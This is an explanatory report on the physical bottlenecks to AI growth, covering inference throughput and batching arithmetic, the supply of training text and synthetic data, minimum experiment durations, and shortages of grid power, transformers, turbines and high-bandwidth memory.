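Requests served in one batch can share this reading. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a small batch uses only some of its parameters, but a batch of more than about 100 requests uses nearly every expert.

Suppose that each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. For B requests at once, moving the data for the whole answer takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. The 869 is for reading the parameters 1,000 times, and the 0.5B is for the stored contexts, which requests can't share. The arithmetic takes about 1.5B milliseconds, mostly for reading prompts. The chips can do the prompt arithmetic for new requests while they wait for data for the current ones, a technique called chunked prefill. The two times are equal at about 870 requests:

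| Requests at once | Moving data, ms | Arithmetic, ms | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 | 150 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1,069 | 600 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1,304 | 1,305 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 1,869 | 3,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

Increasing the batch size up to 870 requests raises the rack's total output and slows each user only slightly. Beyond that, larger batches slow everyone down without raising total output. These are ideal speeds, and real racks are considerably slower.

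Batching also saves energy. Ho and colleagues use a figure of 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit for separate memory chips. At that rate, reading 500 gigabytes takes 20 joules. Sharing the read among 870 requests reduces this to about 0.02 joules per token.

### Long contexts

Longer prompts take more arithmetic per token, because the model compares each token with all those before it. With 25,000-token prompts, arithmetic replaces bandwidth as the limit at only 130 requests. The rate of increase in arithmetic depends on the model's design. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the wait for the first token grew with the square of the context length in two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it in two Claude 5 models.

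This example assumes the model reads every prompt from scratch, but AI agents mostly don't. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and each step adds a little to a context that is already in memory. In the coding sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, the median request had 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, and the chips could reuse most of the input from earlier steps. Such requests need little arithmetic to process the prompt, but the chips still have to read the long stored context for every output token.

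*SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) traced this bottleneck on H100 chips running models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. As the total context in a batch grew, reading it used up the memory bandwidth while much of the arithmetic capacity stayed idle. Larger batches then added delay but hardly any output.

Newer models ease the problem by compressing the context they store. DeepSeek-R1 needs 67 times less memory per token of context than GPT-3 did. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* reports that DeepSeek-R1's method, latent attention, also does over 100 times more arithmetic per byte than the standard method, which is close to the ratio that suits current chips. Kimi K2.6 also uses latent attention, so the figures in the table already include this gain.

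### How fast could one answer be?

Faster memory helps only until communication between chips becomes the bottleneck. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research division, estimate the maximum speed with a model called LIMINAL. It adds a third term to the rule:

time per token = max(t_arithmetic, t_data) + t_sync

The last term is synchronisation time, which chips spend combining their partial results. LIMINAL assumes three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds with more than 16 chips.

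Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers. On 128 chips that each read 4 terabytes a second, with 8-bit parameters, the calculation for a single user is approximately:

- **Reading the parameters:** 405 GB ÷ 512 TB/s = 0.79 milliseconds
- **Synchronising:** 126 × 3 × 1.5 microseconds = 0.57 milliseconds
- **Total:** 1.36 milliseconds, or about 740 tokens a second

LIMINAL's own results for this set-up are 743 to 776 tokens a second, depending on the context length. Even infinitely fast memory would raise the speed to only about 1,760 tokens a second, because synchronisation would still take time. Davies and colleagues therefore conclude that faster memory is largely wasted unless each exchange takes around a microsecond or less. They say that short enough exchanges, combined with the faster memory now in development, could allow more than 2,000 tokens a second.

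At 10,000 tokens a second, each token must take 0.1 milliseconds. Even if reading memory took no time, each of Llama's 378 exchanges would have to take less than 0.26 microseconds. Reading the parameters in 0.1 milliseconds would need a bandwidth of about 4,000 terabytes a second, eight times what the 128 chips provide. Davies and colleagues conclude that this speed will require smaller models, shorter contexts or algorithms that produce several tokens at once.

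The speed of light is a much looser limit. Light crosses the height of a rack in 0.01 microseconds, so 378 crossings take about 4 microseconds. If that were the only delay, the model could produce over 200,000 tokens a second. Nearly all of the actual delay comes from electronics and software.

### Why latency matters more than bandwidth between chips

In training, chips exchange gradients for billions of parameters at a time, so network designers have concentrated on bandwidth. Ma and Patterson of Google argue that latency matters more than bandwidth for inference, because chips exchange small messages very often during decode.

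For one request, a message might contain 10,000 one-byte numbers. A link that carries 900 gigabytes a second sends them in 0.011 microseconds, less than a hundredth of the 1.5 microseconds that LIMINAL allows for a whole exchange, so doubling the bandwidth would save almost no time. With a batch of 100 requests, however, sending the data takes 1.1 microseconds, and bandwidth matters about as much as latency. This may be why *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, which concentrates on large batches, calls for high-bandwidth links.

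Ma and Patterson suggest networks with fewer hops between chips, and switches that combine partial results as they pass through. They also propose stacks of flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, which could hold about ten times as much as today's fast memory. A model would then fit on fewer chips, which would need to communicate less. Flash is slow to start reading and wears out when rewritten, so it would suit a model's fixed parameters better than its constantly changing context.

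### Why services are slower than the hardware allows

Providers usually earn more by serving many users at moderate speed than by serving a few very fast. In one comparison by Davies and colleagues, reducing a 70-billion-parameter model's output from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second per user allowed a larger batch and produced nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

At the extreme, this fills all of the memory with parameters and stored contexts. LIMINAL's baseline chip has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads 4 terabytes a second, so it can read its whole memory about 42 times a second. That limits each user to about 42 tokens a second, which is within the range that commercial services provide, although those services don't publish their batch sizes.

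Another option is to keep the model in memory on the processor itself, which is much faster but holds far less. LIMINAL's version has 512 megabytes per chip, so Llama 3.1 405B would need about 800 chips even without storing any context. According to Ma and Patterson, the companies Groq and Cerebras built chips this way but later had to add external memory.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding partly avoids the limit of generating one token at a time. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model can process these tokens together, as it does with a prompt, because they are already written. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own.

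If each guess has a probability p of being right and the draft model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens gained per pass is

1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ

With p = 0.8 and four guesses, that is about 3.4 tokens. Eight guesses give 4.3, and no number of guesses can give more than 1/(1 − p), or 5. Ordinary writing is partly unpredictable, so p can't reach 1, though code and stock phrases are easier to guess.

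In practice, good versions roughly triple the output of the decode stage at a given batch size, according to Epoch AI. Total output rises only 1.6- to 2-fold, because reading prompts takes as long as before. The method uses idle arithmetic capacity to reduce memory reads, so it stops increasing output once arithmetic is the bottleneck.

Diffusion models draft all the tokens of an answer together and refine them over several rounds. This takes more arithmetic, but chipmakers can supply that more easily than faster memory.

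### How many tokens could the world's chips produce?

Epoch AI applied its rack calculation to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips, in about 48,000 racks, made up some 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. To account for real conditions, Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design as K2.6. In the best fit, chips achieved 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, and each step took an extra 5 milliseconds. That delay is about nine times LIMINAL's synchronisation time for the Llama example, so better engineering could shorten it considerably.

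The corrections reduced the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second for 8,000-token prompts. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of benchmark results, lists 486,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 on the same type of rack. The models and prompts differ, but the estimate seems about the right size.

| Prompt length, with answers of 1,000 tokens | Output tokens per second, all GB200 and GB300 chips |
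|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

These totals amount to between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and prompt length.

Demand is harder to estimate. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as much as employees at Meta or the heaviest permitted users at Apple, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The high end is eight times what the chips could supply with 128,000-token prompts, but a fifth of what they could supply with 8,000-token prompts.

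Epoch AI estimates that demand grows roughly tenfold a year, based on token counts from Google and an estimate for all providers. If demand grows that much while supply grows 3.4-fold, demand triples relative to supply every year, and even the fivefold surplus for short prompts would last only about a year and a half. Usage can't exceed supply, so a shortage would appear as higher prices, usage limits and a shift to smaller models.

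The tenfold figure may be too high. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* reports that Google processed over 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion a year later, a 6.7-fold increase. Token counts also combine input with output and large models with small ones. More than 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, came from stored prompts, which take far less computation to process than new ones. Demand for computing power has probably grown more slowly than the number of tokens, though perhaps still faster than supply.

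### Why the November estimate is higher

The 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity described earlier comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) and is well above the 3.4-fold estimate from May.

Most of the difference probably comes from the type of work. The May estimate assumes that the model reads every prompt from scratch, so arithmetic limits growth in the long run. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the November estimate is for agents with 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens per request. A Kimi K2.6 context of that length takes up about 9 gigabytes. With more than about 55 requests at once, the chips therefore spend longer reading contexts than reading the model, and capacity depends heavily on memory.

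The latest chips improved most at running agents. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 can handle eight times as much of this work as the older H200. The two Blackwell generations, which include the GB200 and GB300, made up about half of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 but 73 percent of its capacity to run agents.

Growth of 4.6-fold a year is unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow 3.3-fold a year too, which is close to the May estimate. Nvidia's Rubin chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. The November figures are also theoretical, and in a test with the newer Kimi K3 model, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated output.

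### Why speed matters for long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out long calculations before they answer, and agents may write millions of tokens over the course of a task. If each step depends on the previous one, the time needed is the number of tokens divided by the speed:

| Tokens per second | 100,000 tokens in sequence | 10 million tokens in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
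| 2,000 | 50 seconds | 83 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |

More chips let more chains run at once, but beyond a certain point they don't make any single chain faster. Running chains in parallel can help when a problem splits into independent parts, or when a computer can check many possible answers and keep the best. It helps less with a long proof or a large program in which each step builds on earlier results.

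Generating tokens faster doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for other things. Suppose an agent generates 100,000 tokens at 40 a second and spends another ten minutes waiting for tests to finish. The task takes about 52 minutes. At 2,000 tokens a second it takes about 11 minutes, and at 10,000 it still takes just over ten.

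## How fast can new data and experimental results be gathered?

A programming agent may wait ten minutes for its tests to finish. A biologist may wait weeks for a result and a doctor years, and a faster model wouldn't shorten either wait. AI developers have mostly avoided such waits because people had already written down much of what they know about the world. At recent growth rates, the largest training sets will match the usable supply of public text around 2028. Models can keep improving at mathematics and programming after that, because a computer can check their answers. Much other new knowledge has to come from experiments, which limit how fast knowledge can grow but not how much it can eventually grow.

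### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* how much text is on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Once they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, the median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Epoch AI, where they did this work, has also described the figure as 500 trillion words, but the calculation is in tokens. At 0.8 English words per token, the median is about 400 trillion words.

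Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise useless. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. But training on the same text repeatedly can make a dataset as useful as one up to about five times its size. With both adjustments, the usable stock is about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three.

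The stock of text on the web grows slowly. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the indexed web would grow by 50 percent by 2030, or about 7 percent (35 trillion tokens) a year. Training sets for leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, about as much text as the indexed web gains in a year. Some of that new text may not be written by people. In a July 2026 sample, Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release.

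If training sets grow 2.7-fold a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, they will reach the size of each body of text after the following times:

| Text | Tokens | Years from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 1.4 |
| Usable public text, allowing for quality and repetition | 300 trillion | 2.2 |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 2.8 |
| All text online, including private messages | 3,100 trillion | 4.6 |

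The second row gives a date in late 2028. Villalobos and colleagues had also estimated 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032, and *AI in 2030* still expected that training runs could use the whole stock before 2030. Training a model on all of it with 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. Developers who use more tokens per parameter would run out about a year earlier.

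The growth rate is the weakest part of this forecast. DeepSeek's training set only slightly more than doubled in the roughly 18 months between its V3 and V4 models. At that pace, about 1.7-fold a year, reaching 300 trillion tokens would take four years instead of two. Other developers may be much closer to the limit, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets behind several of their largest models.

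Some languages will run short of text much sooner than English. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share applies to tokens, the indexed web has about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, a fifth of the number DeepSeek trained on in all languages.

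Adding private posts and messages would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, and would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write is too slow. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### What can replace human text?

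Images and video are the most obvious substitute for text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, that is about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. But some models use 1,024 tokens for one image and others use 32, so the total depends mostly on how many tokens a developer chooses to use for each image or second. It is also unclear how much a model can learn about subjects like law or chemistry from videos.

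Models can also write their own training text, called synthetic data. They can produce plenty of it, since OpenAI's models were already generating around 100 billion words a day in early 2024. But a model's unaided output can't contain more information about the world than the model took in. Training repeatedly on such output can also cause model collapse, in which rare facts and unusual phrasings drop out and the text becomes more uniform with each round. DeepSeek's engineers filtered mass-produced machine text out of their web data for this reason.

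Synthetic text works better when it stays close to something a person wrote. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) calls this grounding essential. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which replacing about 30 percent of the training text with rephrased versions made training five to ten times faster. Rephrasing adds no new facts, but varied wording helps a model learn the existing ones, as it did with the invented biographies.

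Text with no human source has worked less well. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested whether models learn language faster after training on artificial patterns, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. This helped when added to ordinary training, but when total computation was held equal, training several times on the same 100 million tokens of human text beat every artificial curriculum. The runs were 500 million times smaller than Grok 4's, and the result could change at larger scales.

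Developers can also get more out of the text they have. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes research in which models kept learning from repeated text after the researchers made weight decay 30 times stronger than usual. Weight decay is a standard safeguard against memorising that steadily shrinks a model's parameters. The paper also proposes training a model on how documents relate to one another, then having it write new documents using those relationships. However, Stanford HAI concluded in 2026 that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from general text.

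Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can turn a small amount of human-written data into a much larger amount of training data. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts, or on the order of 100,000 generated tokens for each human one. Unlike plain synthetic text, these attempts provide new information, because each check shows whether an approach works.

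Generating synthetic data takes computation. Epoch AI's rough estimate in 2024 was that producing good enough synthetic data would double the cost of a training run. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, DeepMind used about 100 times as much computation to generate games as to train the model. *AI in 2030* concludes that data as a whole won't stop growth before 2030 as long as either synthetic or visual data proves useful enough. That seems right for programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but it is much less certain for subjects where checking an answer requires physical measurements.

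### Why experiments have minimum durations

Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will probably have to learn from real-world observations and experiments at some point to surpass human knowledge of the world. Many experiments take a fixed amount of time because the process being studied takes that long.

Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day. A biologist who edits the genes of one cell and needs a billion copies must wait for 30 doublings, or about a month. Warmth and nutrients keep the cells dividing near their maximum rate, but better planning can't make them divide every hour.

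An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make. A factory builds it on a silicon wafer in many layers, through hundreds of steps of coating, printing, etching and cleaning, and must finish each layer before adding the next. A designer who finds a fault in the finished chip has to correct the design and wait for another batch.

Clinical trials are slower still. To find out whether a drug keeps more patients alive after five years, doctors have to wait five years. They can sometimes save time by enrolling more people. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 300 heart attacks to give a clear answer, and 2 percent of patients have one each year. The trial then needs 15,000 patient-years, which could be 5,000 patients for three years or 15,000 patients for one. But if the drug takes two years to start working, the one-year trial will miss its effect. Doctors can also measure an early sign,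 such as cholesterol, instead of heart attacks, if earlier and slower research has shown that the sign is reliable.

### Ten experiments in a row

Suppose a project needs ten one-month experiments, and researchers need the result of each one to design the next. If they spend two months thinking after each result, the project takes 30 months. An AI that does all the thinking instantly cuts this to ten months, which is only a threefold gain. Repeating the same sequence in a thousand extra laboratories wouldn't make the project any faster.

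Running experiments in parallel saves a great deal of time within a single step of research. If it takes a month to test whether a compound kills a bacterium, researchers with 100 dishes can test 100 compounds in that month. With one dish, they would need more than eight years.

Laboratories can also guess ahead, much as a draft model does in speculative decoding. If each experiment has ten possible results, they can run the first experiment alongside all ten versions of the second, and then keep only the version that turns out to matter. This takes 11 experiments a month and finishes two steps at a time. Guessing further ahead soon becomes absurdly expensive:

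| Steps covered at a time | Months for ten steps | Experiments in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 55 |
| 5 | 2 | 22,222 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 billion |

This method fails completely if the next experiment needs the physical product of the last one, such as a cell line or a working chip. It also fails if nobody anticipated the result, and unanticipated results are often the most important.

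Better thinking can still save time by making experiments unnecessary. If a good theory reliably predicts the results of six of the ten steps, the project takes four months. The speedup from a superhuman scientist therefore depends heavily on how many experiments it could safely skip, and there is little evidence on that yet.

### The argument that AI will level off near human knowledge

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a much stronger conclusion from the slowness of experiments. It argues that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows. Its author has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and admits having little experience with AI safety.

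The argument is roughly that faster chips and better algorithms are of little use without more data, because they would only produce today's models more quickly. On this view, most human knowledge is in books and on the internet. If developers have already used a tenth of it, using all of it would give them only ten times as much data, and each tenfold increase yields roughly the same modest improvement. Recording everyone's daily life would add little, since writing already condenses what people have learned.

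To go further, an AI would have to produce new knowledge. The essay says that AI will come up with many good hypotheses, but that testing them is slow and getting slower. Its example is drug discovery, which has become exponentially harder over the decades. Simulations don't solve this because they contain only what their designers already know, so a simulated road can't prepare a self-driving car for a situation nobody thought of. Millions of copies of an AI could share what they learn, but each would still have to wait for its own measurements.

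Several commenters replied that better algorithms could extract far more from the same data. People learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text a language model reads, so more efficient learning is clearly possible. One commenter also expected growth to level off eventually, but far above human ability, because neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and a human brain has to fit through the birth canal. The author answered that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, and that even a perfectly efficient learner would run out of things to learn from existing text.

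A commenter who mostly agreed noted that humanity got from identifying plants to quantum physics in small steps over many generations, gathering new information along the way. To keep improving exponentially, an AI would have to gather information at an exponentially increasing rate, and neither the commenter nor the author could think of a way to do that. Others thought the title claimed too much and that there was too little evidence about the limits of knowledge to rule anything out. The author conceded that the title was "a bit of a clickbait" but maintained that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth.

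That last point is true of every exponential, so it doesn't help predict where this growth will end. The essay also treats a limit on how fast knowledge can grow as a limit on how much can be known. Slow experiments might hold an AI's knowledge to linear growth, but it would still pass the human total.

People have already gathered some kinds of information at an exponentially increasing rate, which answers the commenter's challenge. Epoch AI notes that human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015, or about 4,000-fold overall. More and better instruments can multiply the amount of data collected each month, as more cables multiply bandwidth, but they don't shorten the wait for any one result, which is like latency.

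### Mathematics needed no new data

Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of the essay because AI systems had by then been trained on nearly everything mathematicians had published. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

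AI found these proofs without any new measurements of the world. A theorem already follows from its axioms, so a proof contains no new information in Shannon's sense, yet no mathematician had been able to find these ones. The essay's claim that more computing power and better algorithms would give "the current models faster, not better" is therefore wrong for mathematics, where AI went beyond what people already knew.

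The essay does allow one exception, accepting that AI could far surpass people at Go and chess because a computer can simulate those games exactly. Checking a proof is similar, so the exception applies here too. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force was highly unlikely to find it. An AI can try a million ideas in mathematics and learn within seconds which ones work, but if each experiment takes a month, it gets only 12 rounds of trial and error a year.

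### How far this carries to experimental science

Existing data in other sciences probably also contain undiscovered results. One commenter on the essay suggested that this might be especially true of theory-heavy fields and the softer sciences, where human researchers have been poor at accumulating reliable knowledge. An AI could make a lot of progress quickly in these fields, although someone would still have to test the surprising conclusions.

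A model trained on enough experimental results can spare scientists many later experiments, but scientists have to gather those results first. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can often replace a laboratory measurement with a calculation. *AI in 2030* points out that AlphaFold depended on existing databases of experimentally measured structures, and that similar tools for other molecules will need similar databases.

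*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that hardly anyone has studied how long it would take to develop a particular technology if AI labour were plentiful. It starts from a prediction by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it automated AI research. Whether these technologies would follow so soon depends on how hard they are to develop.

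The essay proposes choosing one technology and defining it precisely, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimating how long the work would take. For a drug, that would largely mean adding up the minimum durations of the experiments that must be done in sequence, as in the ten-step example.

Such estimates have sometimes worked. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that rockets could reach space by burning liquid fuel but not gunpowder. But the first rocket to reach space flew 41 years later, so most of the work came after he showed it was possible. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and says the full record might look worse.

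Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks, which is surprisingly fast. This may be the only public estimate of its kind based on explicit assumptions about AI. But solar panels already work, so the estimate is mostly about building more of an existing technology. A new medicine would still have to go through trials, however many robots were available to make it.

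## How fast can electricity and chips be supplied?

Like solar panels, most of what AI needs is existing technology that has to be made in larger quantities. In 2026, companies couldn't make power lines, transformers, gas turbines and memory chips as fast as AI developers wanted them. The world generates plenty of electricity for AI, but developers often can't get several hundred megawatts at a particular site within two years. If sales of AI chips keep growing at their recent rate, those chips will need more memory in 2027 than manufacturers are likely to make.

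### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A country can generate enough energy over a year and still be unable to deliver another gigawatt to a particular town, because the local wires and transformers have to carry the highest load of the year, not just the average.

AI uses a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by about 50 percent. The world used 28,600 TWh in total, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), so data centres accounted for 1.7 percent of that.

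The IEA projected in April 2026 that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, an increase of 465 TWh in five years. Over the same period, the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh every year, and at that rate six months of growth would cover the five-year increase from data centres.

Individual grids are under far more strain. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA report (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), describes the queue of large customers waiting to connect to the main Texas grid. In December 2024 these customers wanted 63 GW in total, and about three-quarters of them were data centres. By January 2026 the queue had grown to over 230 GW, while the most the grid had ever delivered at one time was 85 GW. The queue exaggerates demand, since many of these projects will never go ahead. But even if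 only a quarter of them do, Texas will have to deliver about two-thirds more power than its record.

### The data centres now going up

The IEA's main annual report, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, raised the projection for 2030 slightly, to 1,000 TWh. The agency also uses satellite images to track 93 large sites designed for AI. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), their capacity reached 17 GW in September 2026, ten times the level two years earlier, and will be about 50 GW when they are complete. These are estimates of how much power the sites could draw, so actual use is probably lower.

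A tenfold rise in two years is a 3.2-fold rise each year. AI's total power use has grown more slowly, partly because hardly any sites of this kind existed in 2024.

Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives the report's totals for all data centres: 120 GW of capacity today and another 120 GW that the IEA expects by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. Using 1,000 TWh in a year takes an average of 114 GW, about half of the combined 240 GW. Operators leave room for peaks, breakdowns and servers they haven't installed yet. A grid company usually has to reserve the full capacity anyway, so a data centre can take up more of the grid than its average electricity use suggests.

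### Why a grid connection takes years

Before connecting a large data centre, the grid operator has to study whether the network can carry the extra load safely and which parts need upgrading. New power stations go through similar studies, often done by the same staff. Speculative applications make the wait longer for everyone, because the operator can't easily tell which ones are serious. Spencer and colleagues report waits of five to ten years in many places.

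If the study finds that the area needs a new high-voltage line, the grid company has to choose a route, get permits and often negotiate with hundreds of landowners before it can start building. In 2025 the IEA estimated that the whole process takes four to eight years in advanced economies. A developer can finish the data centre itself in one to three years.

Queues for grid connections also delay the new power stations that would supply the data centres. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of power stations, storage projects and large consumers are waiting to connect, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). The IEA calculates that yearly spending on grids, now about $400 billion, has to rise by half to meet the demand it expects by 2030.

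Some grid operators now require larger deposits, or connect whichever project is ready first instead of whichever applied first. These changes quickly remove speculative projects from the queue, but they don't add transmission lines.

### Transformers and gas turbines

A data centre takes high-voltage power from the grid, and transformers lower the voltage to a level its equipment can use. Buyers used to wait 6 to 12 months for a large transformer. They now wait 24 to 48 months, and up to five years for the largest types, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*. Manufacturers often design large transformers for a single customer, which makes them hard to mass-produce.

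Gas turbines take even longer, about five years for new orders. Spencer and colleagues estimate that the leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year. In 2025 buyers worldwide ordered roughly 130 GW, more than two years of production, including about 54 GW ordered by American buyers.

Data centres caused only part of this rush. About a tenth of the American orders were for turbines to power data centres directly, though utilities in states where data centres are multiplying placed many of the others. Buyers also ordered early because they feared longer waits, and their early orders lengthened the wait further.

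Turbine makers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to go from 20 GW a year in mid-2026 to 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens Energy from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW between 2028 and 2030. Both plans amount to growth of roughly 10 to 15 percent a year, and both companies intend to use their existing factories. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, says the turbine industry had been flat for a decade before AI companies started asking for many times more. If a manufacturer builds a new factory to meet this demand and the demand then falls, it still has to pay for the factory.

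### Memory chips and packaging

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, is made of stacked chips. According to Spencer and colleagues, the leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it per unit in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027.

A gigabyte of AI memory takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A factory that switches from phone memory to AI memory therefore makes a third as many gigabytes, and phones become more expensive. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold, and manufacturers' inventories fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

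A new chip factory takes around two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Analysts think the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then. Expressing this limit in gigawatts allows a direct comparison with the supply of electricity.

Advanced packaging joins a processor and its memory stacks into one unit through thousands of tiny connections. It held back production in 2025, and *World Energy Outlook 2026* expects it to remain a bottleneck in the coming years. Only a few companies can do this work at the required precision, and if they are fully booked, making more processors or memory doesn't increase the supply of finished units.

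Heim says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can afford to build a factory only if it keeps it at least 80 percent busy. The company is still expanding and plans to spend up to $56 billion in 2026. Supplies of materials can also fail. Chipmakers need helium to cool their machines, and in early 2026 the war in the Middle East disrupted production in Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium.

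| What a developer needs | Typical wait in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1 to 3 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| New transmission line | 4 to 8 years |
| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | shortage until at least late 2027; new factories take about 2 years |
| Advanced packaging | no single figure; shortage likely to last several years |

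A developer can wait for most of these at the same time, so the total delay is closer to the longest wait than to the sum of the waits. Ordering early also shortens the delay, and the largest companies can afford to order turbines and transformers before choosing a site.

### Generating power on site

Many American developers plan to avoid the queue by burning natural gas next to the data centre. By August 2026, companies had plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to data centres in the United States, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Plans in Canada totalled 11 GW, and those in the rest of the world totalled 4 GW.

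Most of this capacity is still only planned. The 180 GW would take the leading turbine makers' entire output for more than three years. Spencer and colleagues checked satellite images of 50 GW of planned plants in February 2026 and found that work hadn't begun on three-quarters of the capacity. They expect 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to be running at data centres worldwide by 2030.

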